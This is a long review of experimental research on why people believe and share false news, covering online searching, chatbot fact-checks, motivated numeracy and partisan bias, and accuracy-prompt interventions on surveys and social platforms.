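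A careful reader can be misled in this way without making any error of logic. Suppose the woman with the phone thinks the headline "Senate votes to end overtime pay for nurses" is as likely to be true as false. She assumes that a search will turn up a second report for 90 of every 100 true stories but only 20 of every 100 false ones. When she finds a second report, she calculates that the chance the story is true is 90/(90 + 20), or 82 percent. But if websites copy one another so much that 80 of every 100 false stories have a second report, the chance is only 90/(90 + 80), or 53 percent. In that case, the search gives her almost no evidence about the story but makes her much more confident that it is true.

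### Searches that corrected people

Other researchers have found that searching reduces false belief. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, used a false claim that had long circulated in Japan, that more than 20 percent of people on welfare are Zainichi Koreans (long-term Korean residents). The true figure is about 1.7 percent. One group searched for the truth about this claim for five to ten minutes, while another looked up an unrelated claim about online shopping. Belief in the welfare claim was 26 percent in the first group and 38 percent in the second.

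The researchers had expected people who disliked South Korea to find support for their prejudice when they searched. Instead, belief in the claim among these people was 26 percent with the search and 50 percent without it. Among people who felt more warmly towards South Korea, it was about 24 percent either way. So searching removed nearly all the extra belief that went with the prejudice. It also left people feeling slightly colder towards Koreans, perhaps because they had just read a lot of hostile material. About half of the original participants dropped out, though those who remained in the search and no-search groups were similar.

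Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate how misleading 368 articles were. Some workers only read the article, while others also had to search for evidence and paste in a link to the best they found. Ratings from those who searched agreed better with journalists' ratings. The average rating of three or four searchers predicted a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, compared with about eight workers who only read the article. On political articles, searching also raised the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings from 0.69 to 0.81.

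Some of this benefit may have arisen because the searchers who passed the entry test were more diligent to begin with. Their instructions were more complicated, and 28 percent of the people assigned to search passed the test, compared with 41 percent of those assigned only to read. The workers also rated the articles weeks or months after publication.

Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, showed 106 people in a Zurich laboratory a misleading video about COVID-19 vaccines and then let them search freely. The video reduced trust in the vaccines, particularly among unvaccinated participants. After searching, participants were more favourable to vaccination, whatever they had thought before, and eye tracking showed that they rarely opened or read misleading pages. The study had no group that watched the video without searching, so the video's effect may partly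 have worn off by itself.

Aslett and colleagues found the same rise in false belief months after publication, and they found it for COVID-19 articles too, so neither time alone nor the prominence of the subject explains why their results differ from these. What people searched for probably matters more. The welfare claim is a number that official statistics contradict, and by November 2021 any search about vaccines would return many pages from health authorities. The COVID-19 articles in Aslett and colleagues' experiment made particular claims that were only two or three days old. Kobayashi and colleagues and Resnick and colleagues also made people submit the most useful page they had found, which may have led them to compare sources.

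People seem to choose well when reliable and unreliable pages appear together. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports experiments that placed false results near the top of a search page, above accurate ones. Only 2.6 percent of the people who saw a false result clicked on it, and people trusted it less than an accurate one. Data voids are dangerous because the search returns no accurate results for people to choose.

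Searching can also help people recognize true stories that sound false. In *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*, Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2023) had students in Italy and Switzerland judge six stories before and after looking them up. Three were true, including one about the torture of prisoners with the children's song "Baby Shark". The share of correct judgments about the true stories rose from about 19 percent to 88 percent. Judgments of the false stories, such as one about coconut oil as a remedy for COVID-19, didn't change significantly. True events leave evidence that people can find by searching, but there may be no page refuting a false story.

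### How people search

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed searches recorded by Aslett and colleagues. Among 765 searches about misleading articles, 46 percent came from people who ended up believing the article. Those who rejected it made more searches (1.8 on average, against 1.5 for those who believed it) and saw results from more trustworthy sites. They also used fewer of the headline's words, and fewer still in later searches. Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search.

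That compares some searchers with others, so it can't overturn the finding that people did worse on false articles when they searched than when they didn't. Someone who already suspects a story may, for that reason, think of better questions and search longer. To show that better searching leads to better judgment, researchers have to get people to search better.

Elsweiler and colleagues tested search tips on 200 Americans, who each judged one recent misleading article with a search engine beside it. Four groups saw a tip, such as to use their own words or to make several searches, and a fifth group saw none. The tips made no detectable difference to the quality of the search results, and people in every group made fewer than 1.5 searches on average. Across all groups, 59 percent recognised the article as misleading, 31 percent still believed it and the rest couldn't decide. In the group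 advised to read all the results before typing a search, 78 percent got it right, against 60 percent of those without a tip, but each group had only about 40 people and the researchers hadn't planned to test this difference.

The number of searches people made is a more direct measure of effort than a CRT score. They had a search engine open and a tip in red telling them to make several searches, and most made one or two. These people may not have been reluctant to work, though, since someone who finds two sites that confirm a story can reasonably think she has finished.

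### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can search and read for its users, so it could give them the benefit of looking things up without the effort. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each, some could click to see it, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

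ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only 3 true, 4 false and 13 unsure. Participants who saw its assessments were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Those who saw human fact-checks improved by 18 percentage points, mostly because they believed more of the true headlines.

Participants were 13 points less likely to believe a true headline when ChatGPT had called it false, and 9 points more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT was unsure about it. Perhaps they took "unsure" to mean that the story might well be true, when for a fabricated story it only meant that ChatGPT had no information. This resembles a data void, where users also find nothing that contradicts the claim.

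These results depend heavily on the chatbot. The version that DeVerna and colleagues used often replied that it had no information about an event. In *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) found that models check claims better when they can retrieve relevant material, and that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3. The study measured the models' accuracy, not whether readers believed them.

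Discussing a claim with people may also work better than labelling it true or false. Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The chatbot can answer a believer's own reasons, much as the other students did in Carbone and colleagues' groups, whereas someone who only reads a label has to trust it or ignore it.

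### When extra effort pays

Thinking for longer adds no new facts, so the good and harm it can do are limited. In the experiments that gave people more time, belief in false headlines fell or stayed the same, and belief in true ones hardly changed. Searching gives people new evidence, good or bad, so it can change their beliefs much more.

The earlier rule for checking headlines assumed that a check could expose a falsehood (with probability q) but never make the reader believe one. In Aslett and colleagues' second experiment, searching sometimes did make readers believe a falsehood. Among people who at first correctly called an article false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who at first believed it changed to "false or misleading". For these articles, a sceptic was about three times as likely to be misled by a search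 as a believer was to be corrected. Readers who skipped the search saved effort and believed fewer falsehoods, though they also believed fewer true stories.

If the woman with the phone searches for the headline about nurses, she may find other sites that have copied it. She would have better odds looking up when the Senate is sitting, since nobody has a reason to fake that calendar. That search takes a few seconds, but she will think of it only if she already suspects that the date matters.

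## Studies that set laziness against partisan bias

Whether the woman with the phone questions the date may depend on whether she wants the story to be true. If she detests the party that controls the Senate, she expects it to vote against nurses and has no wish to clear it by checking a calendar. In that case she believes the headline out of loyalty to her own side, and better reasoning might only help her defend it.

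### Why good reasoners might be more partisan

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that it can be in a person's interest to believe what her friends believe, even when they are wrong. One voter's opinion on gun control won't change the law or make her any safer, so she loses nothing by getting the facts wrong. But if her friends treat the subject as a test of loyalty, she could lose their trust and even her livelihood by disagreeing. Kahan and colleagues call adopting a group's beliefs for this reason *identity-protective cognition*, and consider it rational for each person but disastrous for a democracy in which everyone does it.

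Kahan and colleagues expect the best reasoners on opposite sides to be the furthest apart. People can tell what their friends think without being good at weighing evidence. Skilled reasoners have the same reason as anyone else to agree with their friends, and they are also better at finding evidence that their friends are right.

Kahan and colleagues limit this claim to the few facts that have come to signal group membership. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on such questions the researchers expect good reasoners to be more accurate. Kahan also doesn't think that many people define themselves by party. On the blog of the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group he leads at Yale, he treats political outlook as a rough sign of who someone's close ties are with.

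Psychologists Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira proposed a broader *identity-based model* in 2018. In their model, people want accurate beliefs but also want to belong to a group and think well of it. When their party meets those social needs strongly enough, they believe what suits the party at the expense of accuracy. The model doesn't depend on Kahan's claim about good reasoners, so partisan bias could be common even if reflection has no effect on it.

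### The gun-control table

Kahan and colleagues tested their claim in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. Each participant read about a study, looked at a table of its results and said what the results showed. For some, the study was about a skin cream. For others, it compared crime in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that hadn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these numbers:

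| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

The table favours gun control, because crime fell in 25 percent of the cities with it (75 of 298) but in only 16 percent of the cities without it (21 of 128). Crime also rose in most of the cities with gun control (223 against 75), and in more cities with gun control than without it (223 against 107). These two comparisons suggest that gun control makes crime worse, but they are misleading because the table includes far more cities with gun control. As in the bat-and-ball problem, a wrong answer comes to mind first, but readers can correct it using only the information given.

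Kahan and colleagues made a second version by swapping the column headings, so that the quick answer favoured the ban and the correct answer counted against it. They also measured *numeracy*, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers, using nine problems, including the three original CRT puzzles.

Overall, 59 percent of participants gave the wrong answer. When the table was about skin cream, more numerate people did much better whatever their politics. In the top tenth for numeracy, 75 percent read the skin cream table correctly, compared with 57 percent for the gun table. The next table shows how much more likely, in percentage points, a highly numerate person (seven problems right) was than a less numerate one (three right) to read the gun table correctly.

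| | Correct answer suits own side | Correct answer suits other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy helped people find the correct answer only when that answer suited their political side. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their side than when it didn't. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

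Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to effort. A numerate Democrat who sees that the quick answer counts against gun control has a reason to look again, and she can do the sum. If the quick answer favours gun control, she accepts it without checking. Less numerate people can't do the sum even when they would like the result.

On this explanation, numerate people go wrong because they avoid effort. When they like the hasty answer, they make the same mistake as everyone else, rather than reasoning their way to a false conclusion. If so, getting them to do the calculation every time should close the gap, and someone who blames laziness would recommend the same thing.

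An earlier experiment by Kahan comes closer to showing people using reflection to defend their side. He told American partisans that the CRT measures open-minded, reflective thinking, then told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it and others that people who doubt climate change do. According to *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), participants on the left thought the test more valid when told that believers in climate change score higher, and those on the right thought it more valid when told that sceptics do. This gap was largest among people with the highest CRT scores, although the task required no calculation that others could have skipped. Kahan and colleagues suggest that reflective people were quicker to see what the information implied for their side, and then used their reasoning to accept or reject it.

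### Attempts to repeat the result

The 20-point difference between the 45-point and 25-point gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Other researchers soon tried to measure it more precisely. One early attempt, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people in general read the numbers in favour of their own side, but it did not find that numerate people did so more than others. A 2017 guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project blog questioned whether that experiment was close enough to the original to count as a replication. Kahan and Peters also objected that researchers who had failed to find the effect had used small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

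*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten earlier attempts by independent teams to reproduce the effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. The paper counts the best-known attempt, a preregistered study by Persson and colleagues (2021), as mixed, but *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (Yilmaz and Ståhl, 2025) cites it as a failure.

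To address the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The team randomly assigned each participant to a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers that Kahan and colleagues had used.

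Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side. But numeracy helped almost equally whether the answer suited them (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was the reverse of Kahan's. An answer that suited their side raised the chance of being right by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy, but by only 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, among those above it. Only the tax question showed a pattern like Kahan's, and it was not statistically significant.

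This is better evidence than the original experiment because the sample was twice as large and the study covered more topics. It counts against the idea that skill at reasoning widens the partisan gap, but it supports the existence of the gap, which the identity-based model predicts.

Studies with other materials mostly agree. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that people judged fictitious climate studies in line with their attitudes. More numerate people treated the opposing studies more evenly, but the researchers couldn't tell whether numeracy changed how far people favoured their own view. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres looked at a range of contested scientific questions and found only weak evidence that sophistication increases partisan disagreement.

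Kahan's participants were given all four numbers, but people following a political argument have to decide which numbers to look for. Justwan and Baumgaertner (2025), in *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior*, let Americans choose what to see before judging a cash bail reform. People with higher CRT scores were more likely to collect all the figures needed for a proper comparison, and they consulted a broader range of outside sources. This fits poorly with the idea that reflective people mainly look for evidence that supports their own side.

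### The same gap without a motive

Democrats and Republicans read different news and know different people, so they come to an experiment with different beliefs about the facts, which could produce a partisan gap even without loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard kinds of experiment can't separate the effects of these beliefs from those of loyalty. In one kind, researchers describe the same study to everyone but reverse its result, as Kahan did. In the other, they attribute the same information to the reader's own party or the opposing one. Reversing a result to make it less welcome to a reader also makes it less likely to be true given what she already believes.

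Suppose a reader who cares only about the truth is 90 percent sure that gun bans cut crime, and has to judge the quality of a study which concludes that they raise it. She assumes that half of all studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer nine times in ten, and that a poor one is right half the time. She expects a sound study to conclude that bans raise crime with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a poor study to do so with probability 0.5. So she puts the chance that this study is sound at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or about 26 percent.

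| Reader's earlier belief that bans cut crime | Her estimate that the study is sound |
|---|---|
| 90% | 26% |
| 60% | 46% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 10% | 62% |

The two readers with mild opinions differ by 8 points and the two with firm opinions by 36, though none of them is defending anything. Yilmaz and Ståhl credit Pennycook with suggesting that reflective people have more developed beliefs about politics. If so, the most reflective people could be furthest apart in an experiment like Kahan's on the CRT even if none of them reasoned from loyalty.

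The gun table is a harder case because opinions about guns have no bearing on what the numbers show, though they can affect who does the sum. In the earlier rule, a reader checks when p × q × V > C. In Kahan's account, a numerate Democrat looks again because she would value finding a mistake (a high V). She might equally look again because the quick answer contradicts what she thinks she knows, so she suspects a mistake (a high p). Kahan and colleagues had one result of this sort that they hadn't predicted. Even after adjusting for politics, people were 26 points more likely to be right when the correct answer was that crime increased. The researchers suggest that many participants of all outlooks expected the ban to fail. If so, this nonpartisan expectation changed the answers about as much as party did among the less numerate.

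Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of earlier beliefs from that of party by asking people for their position before showing them the table. People were 6.1 points more likely to read the table correctly when it agreed with their earlier belief. They were still 8.1 points more likely to do so when it agreed with their party's side, so the measured beliefs explained little of the partisan gap. But a brief question about someone's position is a crude measure of everything they believe about a subject, and a better measure might explain more.

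In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues took earlier beliefs into account from the start. In their first study, 501 Mechanical Turk workers rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true, such as one saying that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Trump. After each rating, a signal appeared saying TRUE or FALSE, which participants knew to be correct two times in three. They later rated every statement again. Someone who had rated a statement's chance of being true at p should, after a TRUE signal, move to

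p × ⅔ / [p × ⅔ + (1 − p) × ⅓] = 2p/(1 + p)

A person who started at 50 percent should therefore move to 67 percent. If she moves to 75 percent when the news is good for her party but only to 60 percent when it is bad, she is biased, whatever she believed at the start.

People with higher CRT scores came closer to the correct figure, and Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that they were more biased towards their party. But a bare TRUE or FALSE contains no details for a skilled reasoner to dispute. A news story with sources, dates and motives gives them more to use in defending their views, so the experiment may have excluded the kind of reasoning Kahan had in mind.

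They measured beliefs because people can criticise evidence and still learn from it. In a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Yet they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Likewise, a partisan who scoffs at an unwelcome story may believe it a little more than before.

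### Scoring a partisan

Pennycook and Rand found that people told true headlines from false ones better when the headlines suited their own side, and took this as evidence against partisan reasoning. But partisan bias can produce the same result. Cora, from the earlier example, tells true from false equally well for both parties' headlines, but the simple difference between her rates of belief doesn't show this. She believes 60 percent of the true headlines that suit her party and 40 percent of the false ones, a difference of 20 points. For the other party's headlines, she believes 30 and 15 percent, a difference of 15 points. She seems more discerning about her own side's news only because her bias makes her so reluctant to believe the other side's that there is less room for a difference.

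Their participants rated accuracy on a four-point scale instead of answering true or false, so the size of this distortion in their data is uncertain. But people can be better at telling true from false among friendly headlines and still have a lower threshold for believing them. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (2022), Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argued for scoring discernment and threshold separately, and reanalysed existing data on partisan bias and cognitive reflection that way. Pennycook and Rand (2021) also distinguish discernment from overall belief, which they compare to the threshold.

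Sultan and colleagues had enough data to estimate both. In their 31 American experiments, people leaned towards "true" when a headline suited their politics and towards "false" when it didn't (β = 0.29). Democrats and Republicans did so about equally. Partisan fit had no reliable effect on truth sensitivity (β = 0.10, with a likely range of −0.01 to 0.20). This partisan lean was stronger among people with higher CRT scores (β = 0.16), as Kahan would expect.

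The formulas for d′ and c turn these estimates into rough rates of belief. The table compares readers one standard deviation above and below the average CRT score, and headlines one standard deviation above and below the average partisan fit.

| Reader and headlines | d′ | c | True headlines believed | False headlines believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reflective, suits own side | 1.52 | −0.06 | 79% | 24% |
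| More reflective, suits other side | 1.52 | 0.31 | 67% | 14% |
| Less reflective, suits own side | 0.86 | −0.17 | 73% | 40% |
| Less reflective, suits other side | 0.86 | 0.04 | 65% | 32% |

More reflective readers believe far fewer of the falsehoods that flatter their own side than less reflective readers do (24 percent against 40). The classical reasoning account predicts this result, and its rival predicts the opposite. But party shifts the threshold for belief further among more reflective readers (0.37 against 0.21), as the rival account predicts. The resulting gap in belief between friendly and unfriendly falsehoods is only slightly wider for them, at 10 points against 8 for less reflective readers.

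Sultan and colleagues call this effect of reflection small and advise caution, partly because large representative studies have failed to find one. They add that researchers have measured reasoning ability in many ways, including numeracy, education and intelligence, and may not all have been studying the same thing. The evidence for an effect of partisan fit itself is stronger, although familiarity may explain part of that effect.

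Bertram Gawronski, who worked with Batailler on the signal detection paper, told PsyPost for its report *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility* that readily accepting what fits one's beliefs matters much more than being unable to tell true from false. In one of his experiments, most people thought they were better than average at recognising fake news. Those who rated themselves more highly tended to show more partisan bias, and their confidence gives them less reason to check what they read.

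Truth sensitivity matters more for some subjects than for others, though. For political headlines, Hubeny and colleagues also found that it mattered less than the threshold, but for vaccine claims it usually mattered more. Gawronski's point, like the CRT correlations, is about differences between people, not what the average reader would gain by thinking longer.

### Paying people to be right

If partisan loyalty makes people misjudge the news, rewarding accuracy should reduce the bias. In 2023 Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and others reported four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged political headlines. Some were offered a bonus for correct answers. The bonus made people more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mainly because they became more likely to believe true headlines that suited the other party. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines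 their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

One explanation is that a bonus raises V, the value of catching a mistake, so people put effort into thinking about headlines they would otherwise have dismissed. The bonus needn't be large, since players studied by Kool and colleagues seemed to give up a slower plan for a cent a game.

The other explanation is motive. Without a bonus, a Democrat may call a story that embarrasses Democrats false because she enjoys saying so, or because believing it would be disloyal. The bonus gives her a reason to set these motives aside. She could do so without thinking any harder, especially if she already suspected that the story was true.

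The results slightly favour motive over laziness. A second look in Bago and colleagues' experiment reduced belief in false headlines and left belief in true ones unchanged, whereas payment mostly raised belief in unwelcome true ones. If payment only made people take longer, we would expect it to have a similar effect to a second look. But people may have dismissed the unwelcome headlines hastily, and payment may have made them reconsider. An experiment that combined payment with a tight deadline could help separate these explanations. If payment still narrowed the partisan gap when nobody had time to think, motive would be the better explanation.

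Neither explanation accounts for the roughly 70 percent of the bias that remained. Some of it may come from partisan loyalty too strong for a small bonus to overcome. Some may come from differences in what the two sides already believe, which payment can't change. A Republican who sincerely thinks a true story is implausible will call it false whatever the bonus for a correct answer.

### Laziness and loyalty together

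The two accounts mostly explain different errors. Reflection is mainly associated with truth sensitivity and party with the threshold for believing a claim, so a reader can be both careless and partisan. The accounts contradict each other only on whether thinking harder makes partisans more partisan. Kahan's experiments suggest that it does, and Sultan and colleagues' estimate weakly supports this. Stagnaro and colleagues found no such effect, and in Bago and colleagues' experiment extra time did not change the partisan gap.

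Effort and loyalty can also affect each other. In Kahan's explanation of the gun table, when people stop thinking depends on their party. That can't fully explain the headline results, because extra time to think didn't narrow the partisan gap.

People's motives for thinking may matter more than how much they think. Yilmaz and Ståhl gave 470 Americans the CRT and a questionnaire on how much they value basing their beliefs on logic and evidence. Among conservatives who valued this highly, more analytic people were more likely to accept scientific claims, while among conservatives who cared little about it, they were *less* likely to. This would fit both accounts, with reflection serving accuracy in the first group and identity in the second. But a second study of 512 people did not replicate the broader finding that analytic thinking goes with acceptance of science mainly among those who value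 rationality, so the result among conservatives needs repeating.

Knowledge also matters. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments on *party cues*, meaning information about which party supports a policy. Telling people more about the policy made them rely less on the cue, but getting them to think harder did not. If a reader knows only which party is behind the overtime vote, thinking longer gives her no other information to judge it by.

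## Sharing and fact-checking on real platforms

People can share a headline before deciding whether it is true. Someone who sees "Senate votes to end overtime pay for nurses" might send it to a friend who is a nurse to find out what the friend thinks, or to a relative who votes for the party in power just to annoy them. Most of the evidence so far is about what people believe, but on social media researchers can usually see only what people share.

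Even some careful readers share things they doubt. *No one is immune to misinformation* reports that 24 percent of surveyed subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter were willing to share possible misinformation. When asked why they shared information they were unsure of, about 38 percent said they wanted a second opinion and 12 percent said they did it for entertainment.

### Sharing without believing

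In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) measured the gap between people's belief in headlines and their willingness to share them. They showed 36 political headlines, half of them false, to 1,015 Mechanical Turk workers who used Facebook or Twitter and sometimes shared political content. Half the workers, chosen at random, said whether each headline was accurate, and the others said whether they would consider sharing it.

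| Comparison | Difference in "accurate" answers | Difference in "would share" answers |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines minus false ones | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Own side's headlines minus the other side's | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Accuracy ratings depended mostly on whether a headline was true, while willingness to share depended mostly on whether it favoured the reader's political side. For example, 16 percent of Republicans rated "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests" as accurate, but 51 percent said they would consider sharing it. Using willingness to share as a measure of belief would have overestimated belief in that story about threefold.

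Pennycook and colleagues compare three explanations for why people share false news. People may mistakenly think the story is true. They may know it is false but share it to help their party. Or, on the *inattention account*, they may not think about accuracy when deciding what to share, because the platform draws their attention to pleasing followers or showing which group they belong to. Most participants said it was important to share only accurate news, which supports the inattention account, though they may have said so to look good.

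The inattention account includes a model in which a person weighs only the considerations she is paying attention to. As an example with invented numbers, suppose sharing a false story is worth 5 to her because it pleases her friends and makes a point against the other party.

| Why she shares it | Cost to her of sharing something false | Total if accuracy doesn't cross her mind | Total if it does |
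|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Preference | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Confusion (she thinks it is true) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

She shares the story whenever the total is above zero, so a reminder about accuracy stops her only in the first row. In the last row she would share a plausible falsehood just as readily after the reminder, because she would consider whether it was true and decide that it was.

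Inattention also differs slightly from the cognitive miser's avoidance of mental effort. A person who dismisses the suicide-vest story as soon as somebody asks about it already knew enough to reject it, so she saved only about a second of thought by not considering whether it was true.

### One question about accuracy

To test the account, Pennycook and colleagues had some participants rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines on Facebook. In two experiments with about 1,500 people in total, those who had rated accuracy were less willing to share false headlines, by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale, and about as willing to share true ones. A third experiment, with 1,268 people, repeated the result and added a group who rated how funny a headline was. Rating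 humor did not change willingness to share, so the effect came from being asked about accuracy, not just from rating a headline.

The reminder discouraged sharing most for headlines that other people had rated least accurate. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the reminder ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across the three experiments. A reminder should therefore do little to discourage sharing of a false headline that most people find believable.

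In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues had 710 people either decide what to share as usual or rate each headline's accuracy just before deciding. Of the false headlines that people would normally have shared, about 51% went unshared when they rated accuracy first, which the researchers attributed to inattention. People shared another 33% after rating them accurate (confusion) and the remaining 16% despite rating them inaccurate (preference).

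These percentages depend on the headlines used. Pennycook and colleagues took their false stories from Snopes, and more plausible ones would presumably have moved some of the 51 percent into the confused group. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a 2026 study of Chinese readers, people were more willing to share the items they had misjudged. The figure for preference may also be too low, because people who have just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to admit they would share it.

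The researchers then tried the reminder on Twitter. They picked 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy, and sent each a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. They randomized the date of each message, so on any day they could compare users who had just received one with users who had not yet received one.

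Fact-checkers had rated news sites from 0 to 1 for trustworthiness. *The New York Times* scored 0.93, Fox News 0.39 and Breitbart 0.16, and the average for the sites these users linked to was 0.34. In the 24 hours after the message, the average rose by 0.007, or 2.1 percent, and by 4.8 percent on days when users would have posted something. The improvement appeared in plain retweets but not in posts to which users had added their own words, which fits the idea that quick sharing involves less thought.

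The Twitter test shows that a reminder can change real behaviour slightly for a day. But it measured quality by website rather than by story, so a true report on Breitbart counted as low quality, and a plausible falsehood in a respected newspaper would have counted as high quality. We therefore can't tell whether people shared fewer plausible falsehoods.

### Repeating the reminder experiments

In 2020 the same group reported that a reminder nearly tripled people's discernment in sharing headlines about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated that experiment as part of a large programme that checks published findings. They used the original procedure, with a few newer headlines that the original researchers supplied.

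Roozenbeek and colleagues found no significant effect of the reminder in their first 701 participants (p = 0.67). Under the programme's rules, they then collected more data, and with 1,583 participants the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Testing the data twice raises the risk of a false positive, and this p-value isn't corrected for that. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was 1.4 times as large with the reminder as without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original study. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimated the effect at about half its original size.

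In the original experiment, the reminder made people more willing to share true headlines, whereas in the replication it made them less willing to share false ones. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that by the time of their study, people may have become better at spotting false claims about the virus. Their control group was indeed more discerning than the original one, which left less room for a reminder to improve their judgment.

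Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, replied by pooling all 20 experiments on accuracy reminders that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included unpublished studies, so the pooled result isn't inflated by publishing only successes, but all the data come from one research group.

| Average willingness to share, from 0 to 100 | No reminder | Reminder |
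|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| False headlines | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| Gap | 5.5 | 9.5 |

The gap grew by about 72 percent, but it was small to begin with. The reminder cut willingness to share false headlines by about a tenth. Across 15 of the experiments, the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the reminder was 0.77, higher than in the earlier studies. Pennycook and Rand say a reminder won't help with misinformation that most of a group believes.

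Reminders worked better for people with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), although they also helped people who got every puzzle wrong. If low scorers shared falsehoods mainly because they forgot to think about accuracy, we would expect reminders to help them most. Perhaps high scorers gain more because they judge accuracy better once prompted to consider it. Reminders had no detectable effect on the third of people who failed most of the attention checks. Roozenbeek and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite pattern, with no clear effect among their most attentive participants, but the difference between attentive and inattentive people was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

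Supporters and critics of reminders disagreed about whether reminders work on Republicans, so they later analysed the data together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, by Martel, Rathje and colleagues, pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants. Reminders improved sharing discernment in all 70 versions of the analysis. It is therefore fairly certain that reminders have an effect in surveys, but the effect may not be large enough to matter on a platform.

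### Reminders as advertisements

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of accuracy reminders that Meta, Facebook's owner, ran on 33 million of its users. Over three weeks, a random group saw an average of about three reminders in place of ordinary advertisements. Some were tips for thinking before sharing, and others were short videos or a message that most Americans care about accurate news. Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or its own software had flagged it.

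In the hour after the first reminder, users who had shared misinformation the week before were 2.6 percent less likely to share any. Based on Lin and colleagues' figures, about 220 of every 10,000 such users would normally have shared some in that hour, and the reminder reduced that number by about 6. The reminder had no detectable effect on how many other posts people shared. It also had no detectable effect on misinformation sharing over the full three weeks.

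The researchers also ran a campaign on Twitter that showed people about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Active users who had recently shared low-quality content became 3.7 to 6.3 percent less likely to share it. The effect seems to last only while the reminders continue.

Lin and colleagues had pointed out beforehand that reminders should do little if most of the misinformation on these platforms is plausible, or if the people who share it sincerely believe it. Some sharers must have been able to recognise what they were sharing as false, or the reminders would have changed nothing. But the effect could be small either because most of the falsehoods were believable or because most people scroll past advertisements, so the results don't show how much of the misinformation is plausible or sincerely believed.

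### Reflective, hostile and habitual sharers

Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) looked at who shares false news when nobody intervenes. For *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*, they gave the CRT to 1,901 Twitter users from the survey recruitment website Prolific and examined their accounts. Those with higher scores shared news from more reliable sources and were choosier about whom they followed. In the announcement from MIT Sloan, the business school where some of the researchers work, one of them calls lack of thinking "an important contributor to undesirable behavior".

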